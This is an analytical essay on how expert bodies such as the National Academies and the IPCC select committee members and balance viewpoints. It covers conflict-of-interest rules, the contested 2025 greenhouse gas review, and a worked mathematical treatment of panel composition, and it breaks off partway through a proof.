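The new policy of September 2021 came too late to apply to the vial committee. The National Academies' *Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* sets out the current separate policies for committees that write reports, committees that plan workshops and boards that oversee the institution. The working rules for committees that write reports are in the *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, last revised on 28 January 2025.

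This form defines a conflict of interest as financial. A person has a conflict if she, her spouse or partner, or a dependent child owns something worth at least $15,000 whose value the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably". Diversified mutual funds don't count. She also has a conflict if she currently works for, advises for pay, testifies for or helps to run an organisation with such an interest. A person with either kind of conflict can serve only as a rare exception.

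The Academies handle everything else through disclosure. Members list relevant relationships from the past five years, including ties to any organisation that has taken a public position on a central issue. They also list their publications, speeches, testimony and social media posts from the same period that take such a position. The Academies disclose these relationships and publications when they announce the committee, and again in its report.

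Some candidates for the compound K committee show how this differs from the earlier rules:

| Candidate | Under the 2003 policy | Under the 2025 form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owns $12,000 of shares in the manufacturer | Conflict of interest, since the threshold was $10,000 | No conflict |
| Stopped consulting for the manufacturer two years ago | No conflict, but a possible bias | The Academies publish the tie |
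| Stopped consulting for it six years ago | No conflict, but a possible bias | Outside the five-year period |
| Testified last year that the limit is too high | A bias to balance | The Academies publish the testimony |
| Is president of a medical society that campaigns for a lower limit | Possibly a conflict | The Academies publish the tie and the society's position |

The last row shows a real change. In 2003, a strong enough institutional commitment could count as a conflict even without money. The new form defines conflicts in financial terms, so the society's president can now join the committee as long as readers know about her post, unless the society has a financial stake. The form also has no question about willingness to change one's mind, so it does little to help staff identify someone who is "totally committed".

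The new rules give the public more information about provisional members. Under the 2016 procedure, these members filled in their forms after the Academies had posted their names, so anyone who wanted to object had little more than a short biography to rely on. For relationships and publications to appear with the announcement, members have to complete the forms first. An objector can then check whether most of a committee has argued for the same conclusion.

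POGO wrote to the Academies in December 2021 that the policy was still too weak. It wanted them to abolish the $15,000 threshold, which let a member of a drug-pricing committee own $14,999 of stock in each of any number of drug companies. It also wanted a ten-year period and disqualification for past ties. It objected to exempting research money that a company awards on merit and without restrictions, because a scientist who depends on such money has reason to stay on good terms with the company.

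The point about the threshold is hard to dispute. The proposal on past ties could exclude the best toxicologists on compound K, since they may well have worked for its manufacturer in the last ten years. POGO would allow exceptions if the Academies explained them publicly, but a field like this might need so many that readers would stop paying attention to them.

POGO also asked the Academies to drop the five-year limit on public statements and to quote or paraphrase each member's statements instead of only linking to them. People tend to defend positions they have taken, and they may do so for longer than five years. A table of members' past positions would also be the easiest way for readers to judge viewpoint balance.

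### The greenhouse gas committee of 2025

Four years later, the Academies had to apply these rules quickly. On 29 July 2025 the EPA, citing the Climate Working Group's report, proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding on greenhouse gases. On 7 August the Academies announced a "fast-track" review of the evidence, to be led by Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton University. According to E&E News' *National Academies launches ‘fast-track’ climate review ahead of EPA rulemaking*, the Academies paid for the review with internal funds and planned to finish by September, in time to inform the EPA's decision.

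Section 15 covers committees that the Academies create under an agreement with a federal agency, but no government agency had asked for the study. The duty to seek balance therefore seems to have come only from the Academies' own policies.

The committee published its report on 17 September, 41 days after the announcement, and concluded that the evidence of current and future harm was "beyond scientific dispute". The schedule left little time for checking the membership. Even if the usual 20-day comment period had opened on the day of the announcement, it would have ended on 27 August, after closed meetings on 20, 25 and 26 August. The rules permit a provisional committee to meet, because it discusses its balance at the first meeting. But replacing a member at the end of August would have been difficult, with the report due three weeks later.

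Republicans in the House of Representatives objected before the report was published. On 3 September, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, requested documents and announced an investigation into possible partisan bias (House Oversight Committee, *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA*, 2025). The Academies eventually handed over nearly 1,500 pages. Most of what outsiders know about the selection comes from Comer's letter of 28 August 2026, but he opposed the report and chose which documents to quote. Comer (2026) makes four main charges about the membership and how the Academies set up the study.

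The unit that ran the study wrote in a planning memo requesting funding that the committee would "not include members who have publicly taken strong positions" on the subject "that could be viewed as politically-driven". Comer says that many of the members had made extensive public statements in line with the committee's later findings. Those statements contradict the memo only if they were political. A climate scientist who has published papers on deaths from heatwaves has taken a position on a central issue and would have to list those papers on the form, but she hasn't necessarily campaigned for anything. Comer's letter gives no examples, so a reader can't tell whether the statements were political.

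The Academies considered the climate scientist Inez Fung for the committee, turned her down, and then used her as a peer reviewer of the draft. In December 2025, their lawyers explained that her work on subjects close to the committee's task had raised "potential concerns of bias". Comer asks how she could be too biased for one role but not the other, and why people with similar records could join the committee.

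A National Academies committee must respond to its reviewers but need not agree with them, and the Academies look for reviewers with a range of views. Goozner and Maudlin reported in 2006 that the Academies didn't check reviewers for conflicts of interest, reasoning that reviewers have no final say. A person with strong views can therefore be useful as a reviewer even if they would be a risk as an author.

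The second question is harder to answer because the decision may have an innocent explanation. If the Academies had already appointed several people with Fung's outlook, adding her could have unbalanced the committee. The report might also have drawn heavily on her own research. But the lawyers mentioned neither possibility in the reason they gave, and the Academies have refused to release the documents about the decision.

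The Academies declared two financial conflicts on the committee unavoidable. Comer says that members also had continuing relationships, which the Academies did not disclose, with organisations that had a financial stake in the outcome. If he is right, this could be a clear breach of the rules, since a current tie of that kind normally excludes a member or requires a public declaration. The exemption for unrestricted research grants might cover some of the ties.

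Comer writes that the Academies had settled on the answer at the start, and he quotes the phrase "beyond scientific dispute" from what he calls the press release announcing the review. But his own footnote dates that release 17 September, when the committee had finished. The phrase describes the committee's finding and doesn't show that anyone had prejudged the question in August.

He has better evidence in a set of emails. On 31 July 2025 Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to a donor about paying for the review. She said that the EPA was relying on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers" and that repeal would end federal investment in cutting carbon dioxide. The donor agreed to fund a report on "the continuing need for CO2 reduction". McNutt may have been right about the Climate Working Group. But as president she chaired the NRC, which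 gave her the final say over who sat on the committee. The Academies screen members for bias and have them discuss it with one another, but the procedure has no comparable step for the person who appoints them.

The Academies have defended the review mainly by pointing to how the committee worked. At the launch, McNutt said federal policy should rest on the best available evidence. When the report came out, Tilghman said it drew on peer-reviewed literature, existing scientific assessments, more than 200 public comments and over a dozen reviewers, according to the American Institute of Physics. In E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the Academies' transparency, though his organisation was suing the government over the Climate Working Group. These are good reasons to trust the report,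 but they don't address a complaint about who was on the committee.

The Academies claim that staff discussions of members' possible conflicts are privileged and protected by the First Amendment. They have also withheld the minutes of the August meetings. They have a real interest in confidentiality, because the balance discussion depends on frankness, and members and staff will talk less frankly about one another's biases if they expect a congressional committee to read the notes. But confidentiality also prevents the Academies from showing that they treated Fung fairly.

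On 17 April 2026, the Republican leaders of a second House committee, the Science Committee, asked about the review's "formation, funding, and expedited timeline" (Office of Rep. Rich McCormick, *SST Leaders Request Information from NASEM on Greenhouse Gas Study*, 2026). They also complained that the Academies are exempt from many of the balance and openness rules for ordinary federal committees. Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution Has ‘Potential Conflicts’* reported that these leaders had received generous donations from the fossil-fuel industry. The donations are a reason to read their letter sceptically, but they have no bearing on whether the committee was balanced.

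Comer also cites as proof of bias a chapter on climate science in a manual for judges that the Academies had published. Critics said that some of its authors had ties to lawyers suing energy companies, and President Trump threatened the Academies' funding over the material. In August 2026 the Academies said they would review how the chapter came about, and their presidents reaffirmed their support for climate science (Clark, 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*). The chapter is weak evidence about how the Academies chose a different group for a different task, though it may reflect badly on the institution.

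Comer gave the Academies until 11 September 2026 to produce the remaining documents and said he would otherwise consider "compulsory process", meaning a subpoena. There has been no public sign of a subpoena since. Democrats won the congressional elections in November and will gain subpoena power next year. Halper (2026), in *Democrats Plan Investigation Into Climate and Science Cuts Under Trump*, reports that Democrats intend to investigate the administration's treatment of science instead. Comer's inquiry will probably lapse without establishing why the Academies rejected one climate scientist and accepted others.

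### Can the Academies exclude outspoken experts and still balance them?

The planning memo and the 2003 policy address the same problem differently. Under the policy, staff appoint people with known views and balance them with others who disagree, while under the memo they leave out people whose views are too well known. Staff can do some of both, but excluding people makes balancing harder in two ways.

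Excluding people who have taken a public position can change the mix of views on a committee. In the compound K example, 50 of the 200 researchers think the limit is too high. Suppose that 30 of them have said so in testimony or newspaper articles because they want the limit changed, while only 15 of the other 150 have publicly defended it. Excluding these 45 people leaves 135 researchers who think the limit is safe and 20 who don't, so the doubters' share falls from 25% to 13%. The chance that a random draw of 12 people includes no doubters rises from about 3% to about 18%.

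These figures are invented, and in another field the majority might be more vocal. The rule leaves the mix unchanged only if each side speaks out at the same rate, and people content with the status quo usually have less reason to write to a newspaper.

The other problem is that staff know where the 45 outspoken researchers stand, but many of the remaining 155 will have left little trace of their opinions. The disclosure form covers only what a person has published or said in public. If staff exclude everyone with a known position, they will find it very hard to tell whether the committee is balanced. They could ask nominees privately what they think, but in 2004 a panel of the Academies advised, in a report on federal advisory committees, that nobody should ask scientists for their personal positions on particular issues. The panel was worried about political litmus tests, with good reason,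 since critics were then accusing the Bush administration of using them. Goozner and Maudlin noticed that the Academies had started to collect such information about their own nominees the year before.

Public objections can have much the same effect as an exclusion rule. In 2004 the Academies appointed William Happer, a well-known sceptic about global warming, to chair a committee on air-pollution rules. The committee also included Brian Mannix, who had criticised those rules in print. Both resigned after protests. CSPI had complained that nobody on the committee leaned the other way, and the Academies could in principle have added someone who did. But removing a member with a public record is easier than agreeing on who should balance them, so each round of comments tends to leave fewer outspoken members without necessarily making the committee more balanced.

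Still, leaving outspoken people out has advantages. Someone who has told a newspaper that the limit is a scandal will find it embarrassing to sign a report that calls it safe. A committee whose members have taken fewer public positions may reason better, and it gives hostile readers less material to use against it. In 2025, however, the policy offered little protection from hostile readers. The memo's promise of a committee without strong public positions gave Comer a standard that few panels of climate specialists could meet, since most people who study the harms of warming have published something about them.

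The Academies would do less damage with a narrower rule that excluded people for campaigning but not for their research findings or scientific opinions. On compound K, they would turn away the epidemiologist who runs a petition for a lower limit. They would accept one whose papers conclude that the limit is too high, and make sure that another committee member disagreed with her. The petitioner could speak at an open session or review the draft, but she couldn't vote, help write the report or file a dissent in either role. If she were the only person able to argue her position well, excluding her would leave it without proper representation on the committee.

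Such a rule would also require staff to apply the same test to everyone and be able to show that they had. The Academies could publish a sentence or two of explanation whenever they reject a nominee for bias. One objection is that this would publicly label as "biased" a scientist who had volunteered to serve unpaid. But the Academies kept their reasons private in Fung's case, and the word still appears next to her name in a letter from a congressional chairman.

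## How the IPCC selects its authors

A National Academies committee usually needs a dozen or two people. The IPCC appointed 664 for its seventh assessment of climate change, due from 2028, and its 195 member governments helped propose them. Its rules also cover the range of views on an author team, which section 15 does not. The founders of several AI panels took the IPCC as a model, so how it handles that rule matters beyond climate science.

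### From a national list to a chapter team

IPCC (2013), an appendix to the principles that govern the panel's work, sets out the procedure. Governments first agree a chapter-by-chapter outline of each report. The IPCC then asks governments and observer organisations to nominate experts who could write each chapter. Observer organisations are outside bodies, such as universities and environmental groups, that the IPCC has admitted to its meetings. Under the IPCC (2025) call for the seventh assessment, members of the IPCC's elected bureau could also nominate experts, and all nominations were due by 17 April 2025.

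*IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) reports that scientists must apply to the IPCC through a national "focal point", often the ministry of environment or the weather service. The focal point assesses the applications and forwards a subset, though some forward every application.

Researchers who hold a minority view can be excluded at this stage, before anyone at the IPCC sees their applications. Suppose an IPCC-style body were assessing compound K, and the health ministry that set the current limit ran the national call. The ministry would have a reason to prefer researchers who think the limit is safe, and few people outside it would know which applications it had held back.

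The UN and the IPCC requested a review from the InterAcademy Council, a global association of science academies. That review, *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), reports that scientists in developing countries felt their focal points sometimes passed over the best candidates, either because they didn't know them or because politics counted for more than qualifications. Some governments nominate nobody. When the IPCC surveyed focal points about its fourth assessment, only about half of those in developing countries had submitted names, compared with more than 90% in developed countries.

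If a government does not nominate a scientist, an observer organisation can, or the people who make the final choice can pick someone they know from publications.

Those people are the bureaux of the IPCC's three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to limit it. Each bureau consists of co-chairs and vice-chairs whom the member governments elect. It fills three roles in every chapter:

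- **Coordinating lead authors**, usually two, run the chapter and pull its sections together.
- **Lead authors**, roughly six to 16 depending on the working group, write the sections.
- **Review editors**, two to four, check that the authors deal properly with reviewers' comments. They don't draft text.

The lead authors can then recruit contributing authors, who supply a paragraph, a graph or some data on a particular point. The bureau doesn't select these people.

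The IPCC first considers nominees' expertise. For the fifth assessment, two working groups scored nominees on formal indicators of expertise, while the third judged the overall strength of each CV. The bureau then adjusts the teams to meet the IPCC's other aims.

### What the IPCC counts

Under the rules, each author team should aim for a range of views and expertise across the natural sciences, technology and the social and economic fields. It should also aim for a balance of women and men, a mixture of people with and without IPCC experience, and a spread of regions, normally with two or more authors from developing countries and never with fewer than one. The bureau must report to the governments on how it chose the authors and how far it met these aims.

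| | Fifth assessment (chosen 2010) | Sixth (chosen 2018) | Seventh (chosen 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominations | 3,598 | 2,858 | 3,771 |
| Appointed | 831 | 721 | 664 |
| Share of nominees appointed | 23% | 25% | 18% |
| From developing countries and economies in transition | About 30% | 44% | 51% |
| Women | About 25% | 33% | 46% |
| New to the IPCC | Over 60% | 53% | None announced |
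| Range of views | None announced | None announced | None announced |

The totals change a little as authors join and resign. An IPCC fact sheet revised in January 2024, for example, gives a total of 743 authors for the sixth assessment, chosen from about 2,827 nominations.

IPCC (2025), which announced the authors for the seventh assessment, includes figures on their region and sex but nothing on their views. So does the IPCC's announcement of the 97 authors selected for a special report on cities. A bureau could describe the range of views when it reports to the governments, but it would have to decide what to count before it could give a number.

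That would be much harder than for compound K, because an IPCC chapter covers dozens of questions rather than one with two main answers. A lead author may expect faster sea-level rise than most colleagues but less damage to crops, and have no opinion about carbon taxes. Sorting 664 people into camps would probably require crude labels such as "alarmed" and "sceptical", which would miss most of the disagreements that matter within the science, so it is reasonable that no figure exists.

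Still, a count gives people outside the selecting bureau grounds to object. When Working Group I submitted its authors for the fifth assessment, the IPCC's full bureau asked it to reconsider their geographical balance. A government that thought a chapter's authors all held the same view would have no comparable count to cite.

Authors' views may also get less attention during selection because nobody reports them. IPCC (2010), the panel leaders' reply to the InterAcademy Council, describes how the working groups picked the fifth-assessment teams. It lists expertise, geographical and gender balance, and experience with assessments, but not views, although the rules already called for a range of them. According to the InterAcademy Council, some co-chairs had considered viewpoint for the fourth assessment, so practice seems to depend on who runs the working group.

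The regional figures depend on how authors are counted. The IPCC's figure of 51% for the seventh assessment includes authors from economies in transition. Tandon found that 50% of authors were citizens of countries in the global south, but only 42% worked at institutions there. Of the 59 authors who worked in the UK, 28 were citizens of other countries. Thirteen authors had posts in Saudi Arabia, but only five were Saudi citizens.

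### Conflicts of interest

In May 2011 the governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, according to *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011) by IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. The policy separates bias from conflict of interest, much as the National Academies do. The people choosing authors are expected to balance strong opinions. An author has a conflict if a current professional, financial or other interest could significantly impair their objectivity or give somebody an unfair advantage. Candidates disclose their interests on a form.

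The IPCC reviewed every author of the seventh assessment under this policy. Those who passed include an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco and five people at a Saudi petroleum research centre, the same number as at the University of Oxford. These six are in a similar position to the aerospace employee in the Academies' example, whose job counted as a possible bias.

### Views that no author holds

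A view can appear in an IPCC report even if nobody on the team holds it, because the authors have to assess the literature as a whole. The IPCC procedures require them to "clearly identify disparate views" that have significant scientific or technical support, and to give the arguments for them. Lead authors must also record views that are scientifically valid but don't fit the consensus. If serious differences remain at the end, the review editors are supposed to make sure an annex describes them.

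Under these rules, the compound K panel whose 12 members all think the limit is safe would have to read the work of the 50 researchers who think it is too high and explain those researchers' reasons. This falls short of coverage, which requires a member who can argue that the limit is too high. But it protects the minority in a way that the National Academies' membership rules can't.

IPCC authors state how confident they are based mainly on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the literature, so proportion is measured against something closer to a body of papers than a group of people. If the 150 researchers who think the limit is safe had published one paper each, and the 50 doubters three each, the papers would split evenly even though the researchers split three to one. IPCC authors are supposed to weigh evidence rather than count papers, which is better than relying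 on either proportion if they do it well.

The choice of authors matters because they decide which views have significant support. In a 2004 email, leaked in 2009, the climatologist Phil Jones of the University of East Anglia wrote that he and his fellow coordinating lead author would keep two papers out of the fourth assessment "somehow". Both papers questioned how much of the recorded warming on land was real. The final chapter cited both, so the safeguard against leaving out such views worked to that extent, although one of the papers' authors disputed the chapter's reasons for dismissing that paper.

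Outside reviewers can object to what a draft leaves out. The drafts of the fourth assessment drew more than 90,000 comments. But the lead authors have the final say, and with that many comments they can miss or dismiss good ones. The InterAcademy Council traced how the report's most notorious mistake, a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, got through review. Six experts reviewed that section in the first draft without criticising it. In the second draft, the next sentence contradicted the claim by saying the glaciers would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. One reviewer pointed this out, but the authors didn't change the text.

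That was a factual error, and nobody had a school of thought to defend. A reviewer probably has a harder time challenging the authors' own position.

### What the 2010 review asked for

The glacier mistake and the leaked emails led the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair to request the InterAcademy Council's review. The review committee wrote that all reasonable points of view should be considered but "need not be given equal weight", and that experts have to judge which ones deserve a mention. It called a team with diverse viewpoints the first step towards considering the full range of views. It considered it equally important to combat confirmation bias, authors' tendency to put too much weight on their own views.

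The committee recommended formal criteria and a formal process for choosing authors, because few of the scientists it heard from knew why the IPCC had picked some people and not others. It also recommended that lead authors "explicitly document" that they had considered a range of viewpoints. It suggested they could do this by citing every paper the team had considered and explaining how the team reached its conclusions.

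The IPCC accepted most of the first recommendation and revised its procedures in 2011. The new text is in IPCC (2011), the decisions of its November session in Kampala. The IPCC already aimed to include a range of views, expertise and regions. The revised rules add gender balance and a mixture of new and experienced authors, and require each bureau to report on how it selected authors. Outsiders can now see what the bureaux are supposed to consider, but they still can't see why a bureau turned down a particular nominee.

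The response on documentation was weaker. The panel's leaders replied in IPCC (2010) that the procedures already required authors to represent differing viewpoints, that past reports had done so, and that better training would help. Under the 2013 procedures, authors are to consider the range of views and describe the important disagreements. The procedures don't require the record the committee had in mind, which would let a reader look up a paper and see why it didn't affect the conclusions.

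Keeping such a record would take a lot of work. The Council put the number of relevant publications at about 19,000 for 2001 to 2005, up from about 5,000 a decade earlier, and IPCC authors are unpaid. They could perhaps limit the record to the main contested findings. Without one, readers can't tell from the published report whether the authors ignored a paper or read it and found it weak.

### Three authors who dissented

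The IPCC has appointed people known to disagree with much of what it reports. The published rules and announcements don't show whether the bureaux chose them because of their views or despite them.

Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had argued for years before the 2001 report that climate models exaggerated future warming. In the models, warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, which causes further warming. Lindzen thought that processes in the tropical atmosphere would weaken or even reverse this feedback. The IPCC made him a lead author of the chapter that covered this question. The chapter discussed the uncertainties about water vapour at length, but concluded that the balance of evidence favoured a positive feedback about as strong as the one in the models.

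Lindzen later distinguished between the chapters and the summary. In May 2001 he told a US Senate committee that IPCC coordinators pressed authors to tone down their criticism of models. He also complained that most people read only the summary for policymakers, in which governments have a say over every line. In June 2001 a National Academies committee that included Lindzen called the full report on the physical science an admirable summary of research.

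John Christy, later a member of the Climate Working Group, was a lead author of the 2001 chapter on observed changes in climate. He and Roy Spencer had built a satellite temperature record that showed much less warming in the lower atmosphere than thermometers showed at the surface. The summary included this finding, reporting that the lowest 8 kilometres of the atmosphere had warmed by about 0.05°C per decade since 1979, and the surface by about 0.15°C.

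Much of the gap came from an error in how Christy and Spencer had corrected for the drift of the satellites. Other researchers found the error in 2005, and the corrected record showed more warming. A 2006 US government review, which Christy co-wrote, concluded that the global discrepancy had largely disappeared. In hindsight, including the minority's evidence therefore made the 2001 report less accurate on this point. But the satellite record was serious evidence at the time, and leaving it out would have made the report worse, even though it would have looked better later.

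In 2010, Christy told the InterAcademy Council's committee that IPCC chapters don't always cite alternative views when the lead authors disagree with them. The same year, in *Nature*, he proposed replacing the IPCC's reports with a Wikipedia-like text that scientists of different opinions would continually update.

Richard Tol, an economist, accepts that people are warming the planet but expects moderate warming to do fairly little economic damage. He was one of two coordinating lead authors of the chapter on key economic sectors in the 2014 report. He had already complained in public that, after the governments discussed the Council's recommendations, the first message to authors assured them that the decisions were good for the IPCC without explaining what they were (Pielke 2010).

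The chapter drew on Tol's own surveys of climate damage estimates. The summary for policymakers reported that roughly 2°C of additional warming would cost between 0.2% and 2% of global income, though it warned that the losses were more likely than not to be larger. In 2014, Tol had to publish corrections to errors in one of those surveys, from 2009.

He also joined the team drafting the summary but then left. He said that an early draft had presented climate change as a set of manageable risks, and that later drafts had dropped this message and become alarmist. He later argued that the problem starts with nominations. In his view, environment ministries often choose the candidates, and scientists who worry about climate change are more likely to study it, which results in a group of people who reinforce one another's beliefs.

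His argument about the ministries is plausible, but they don't all lean the same way, since some governments depend on oil exports. His other point is about climate science as a whole, not the IPCC. If worried people are more likely to become climate scientists, even a panel that matched the field perfectly would share its lean. Correcting for that would mean giving extra seats to people because few of their colleagues agree with them.

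Being an author helped these three to different degrees. Christy had a dataset that nobody could ignore and Tol ran a chapter, while Lindzen had a hypothesis that his fellow authors could discuss and reject. Lindzen and Tol were more critical of the summary than of the chapters. This may be partly because a disagreement that can get two pages in a chapter may get only half a sentence in a summary. The criterion on range of views also applies to summary authors, but no rule required the IPCC to replace Tol with someone of similar opinions.

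### Does a more diverse team write a different report?

Researchers have counted IPCC authors by country, sex and institution for years. Women made up 8% of authors in the first assessment in 1990, and most of the men came from North America and Western Europe. In the fourth assessment's report on impacts, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, with about 6% of the world's population, supplied about 44% of the authors, including contributing authors. By the sixth assessment the developing countries' share was much larger, but countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income, where about half of humanity lives, still had only 14% of the authors.

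These figures mean that the reports rely heavily on people from a few countries and universities. One would expect this from a body that selects on publications, because rich countries pay for most research. A high share of American authors therefore doesn't show that the bureaux favour Americans over equally qualified people.

Corbera and colleagues (2016) studied where members of the fifth-assessment team on limiting climate change had trained and whom they had published with. American and British institutions dominated as training sites, including for authors from the global south. A small number of authors regularly wrote papers together. Economists, engineers and natural scientists were central, and scholars from the humanities hardly took part. The researchers concluded that wider geographical participation may add less variety of viewpoint than people had assumed.

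The study by Corbera and colleagues is the best evidence that the criteria the IPCC counts are a poor substitute for one it doesn't count, the range of its authors' views. An economist from Delhi and one from Madrid who wrote their doctorates at the same American university may have learned the same models. They may still disagree about who should pay for cutting emissions, because they have lived in countries with very different incomes. Shared training makes similar views more likely, but the researchers measured careers and co-authorship and didn't ask the IPCC's authors what they thought.

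A dispute over the second assessment, in 1995, suggests how a team's make-up can affect content. A chapter on the economic costs of climate change valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Developing countries objected strongly, which held up approval of the report. The figures came from a standard economic method based on how much people would pay to reduce a risk of death, and richer people can pay more. Authors from poorer countries might have seen the problem before the draft reached governments. But economists from those countries with the same training might have used the same method, so a philosopher from any country could have been at least as useful.

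Appointing people doesn't guarantee that they influence the text. A chapter usually has one coordinating lead author from a developed country and one from a developing country or an economy in transition. In interviews, IPCC participants indicated that the one from the developed country was generally in charge. One coordinating lead author of the fourth assessment said that half of the chapter's lead authors were not competent. An African author gave a different explanation in Gay-Antaki and Liverman's (2018) survey of women on IPCC teams. She said that she had good English, felt confident and was as qualified as the others, but "I was never listened to". Slow internet connections and a lack of research assistants also limit the influence of authors from developing countries.

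Contributing authors, whom the bureaux don't choose, can shift a panel's balance back towards industrialised countries. About 90% of them in the first four assessments came from these countries, largely because lead authors tend to ask colleagues they already know.

A proper test of whether an author team's composition changes its report would have two differently composed teams assess the same literature, but the IPCC appoints only one. Comparing past reports can't settle the question, because the shares of women and of authors from developing countries rose over the same decades in which the evidence on climate change grew enormously. Any change in the reports could have come from the new evidence.

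### American nominations after the withdrawal

The United States had 74 of the 721 authors in the sixth assessment, more than any other country. It has 55 of the 664 in the seventh, a fall from about 10% to 8%, and Britain now has more. Tandon connects this to disruption of the usual federal nominations in early 2025, when the Trump administration pulled out of an IPCC meeting in China and ordered federal scientists to stop work on the assessment. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the main federal agency for climate research, had eight authors in the sixth assessment. It has one in the seventh, who is listed as having retired in April 2025.

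The fall would probably have been much larger if governments alone could nominate scientists. American universities with observer status made nominations instead, with help from the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society.

In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC. The bureaux had chosen the authors five months earlier, and the selection rules don't make an author's place depend on whether their government takes part. It is unclear what leaving the IPCC means, because its procedures define members as countries that belong to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization. American scientists can still write for the IPCC, but they have no focal point to nominate them, and federal employees may not get permission or money to attend meetings.

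The withdrawal will matter more when the IPCC next needs many authors, for an eighth assessment. Observer organisations will then have to make almost all of the American nominations, and the bureaux can add people they know from publications. The withdrawal matters less for the seventh assessment's synthesis report, which combines the three main reports, because the IPCC's chair proposes the writing team and the bureau approves it.

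The Trump administration has also given up its simplest way to get dissenters onto the author teams. Participating governments can nominate anyone they like, so in 2025 the administration could have nominated all five members of its Climate Working Group. The bureaux could have rejected them, but would then have had to explain to the governments how the teams they chose reflected the range of scientific views. Universities and scientific societies are less likely to nominate people like Christy, so the next list of American candidates may well represent a narrower range of views than a federal list would have.

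## What balancing by viewpoint does to a panel's estimate

An IPCC chapter is more likely to have no author who shares John Christy's views if fewer people with those views receive nominations. This chance depends mostly on how common the views are and how many seats the chapter has. A body can remove the risk by reserving seats for a minority, but this changes the average of the panel's estimates, sometimes by a lot. The new average may or may not be more accurate.

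### How often a random panel misses a view

Suppose a body draws a panel of *n* members at random from a large field in which a share *p* holds some minority view. Each member has probability 1 − *p* of not holding that view, so the probability that no one on the panel holds it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of the field holding the view | Chance that 12 members miss it | Chance that 20 members miss it | Members needed for a 95% chance of including it |
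| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3% | 0.3% | 11 |
| 10% | 28% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 89% | 82% | 299 |

The last column gives the smallest *n* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.05. The top row applies to the doubters about compound K, who made up a quarter of the field. Rarer views are a much bigger problem, because few bodies could run a panel of 59.

The chance of missing a view also grows with the number of views. If a field has four separate minority views, each held by 10% of the experts, a random panel of 20 will miss at least one of them about 42% of the time.

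If members recommend like-minded colleagues, real panels will miss minority views more often than the formula implies, so a body that wants those views represented shouldn't rely on chance or panel size. It can reserve a seat, which guarantees inclusion and distorts the panel's proportions only slightly. On a panel of 20, one reserved seat gives a view held by 1% of the field 5% of the seats.

### What equal seats do to the average

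Equal balance is a much bigger intervention. Take an invented field of dam engineers who have to estimate the chance that an ageing type of dam will fail within 50 years. Ninety per cent of them put it at 5%. The other 10% think that water is wearing away the rock underneath, and put it at 40%. The mean for the field is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%.

A panel with ten members from each school has a mean of

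0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%.

If 90% of the engineers instead say 40% and 10% say 5%, the field's mean rises to 36.5%, but the equally balanced panel's mean stays at 22.5%.

| Panel of 20 | Mean if 90% of the field say 5% | Mean if 90% of the field say 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional (18 from the majority, 2 from the minority) | 8.5% | 36.5% |
| One reserved seat (19 and 1) | 6.75% | 38.25% |
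| Equal (10 and 10) | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The bottom row doesn't change because the calculation doesn't use the shares. Someone who hears only that the panel's average was 22.5% can't tell whether most engineers think the dams are fairly safe or dangerous. The median doesn't help either, because the median engineer in the original field says 5%, while on the equal panel any number between 5% and 40% has ten members on each side.

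Random panels are right on average, though any single one can miss. Each extra member of the minority raises the mean of a 20-member panel by 1.75 percentage points. A random panel's mean typically differs from 8.5% by about 2.3 points, much less than the 14 points by which equal seats shift it.

### Undoing the distortion

The distortion is easy to reverse if the members give separate estimates and the organisers know each school's share of the field. The organisers average the estimates within each school, then weight each average by that share. For the dams, this gives 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, which is 8.5% again. This is equivalent to counting each of the ten majority members 1.8 times and each of the ten minority members 0.2 times.

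Pollsters do much the same when they interview extra people from a small group to learn more about it, then weight the answers down to match the group's true share of the population. The equal panel likewise provides ten dissenting estimates where a proportional panel would provide two, so it gives a better idea of what the dissenters think and how much they differ among themselves.

Reweighting also reduces the error from an unrepresentative choice of dissenters. If the organisers picked the most outspoken ones, who say 60% where their school typically says 40%, the equal panel's plain average would rise from 22.5% to 32.5%, while the reweighted average would rise only from 8.5% to 10.5%. Reweighting requires an agreed reference population and an accurate survey of its views. If dissenters were really 20% of the field, for example, the correct mean would be 12%, not 8.5%.

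None of this works on a jointly written text. If the 20 engineers sign a report that calls the risk of failure "substantial", it contains no separate majority view to weight by 1.8. They might instead write that estimates range from 5% to 40%, which is accurate but would be equally accurate for the reversed field.

Discussion also changes the members' estimates. An engineer who joined the panel with an estimate of 5% may move to 15% after hearing about the rock. She may well be better informed, but her estimate no longer reflects what engineers outside the room think, so even a record of the members' final estimates couldn't restore the field's mean. The organisers would have to collect the estimates before the discussion starts.

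### Closer to the field or closer to the truth?

So far the standard has been the field's own average, and the field may be wrong. A result that people often cite in favour of diverse panels bears on this. Let *x* stand for each member's estimate, *m* for the mean of the estimates and *t* for the true value. Then

(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*x* − *t*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)².

The squared error of the panel's mean estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. This is the *diversity prediction theorem*, in which "diversity" means only that variance.

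The proof takes a few lines. A member's error, *x* − *t*, is the sum of (*x* − *m*) and (*m* − *t*). Squaring it gives

(*x* − *t*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)².

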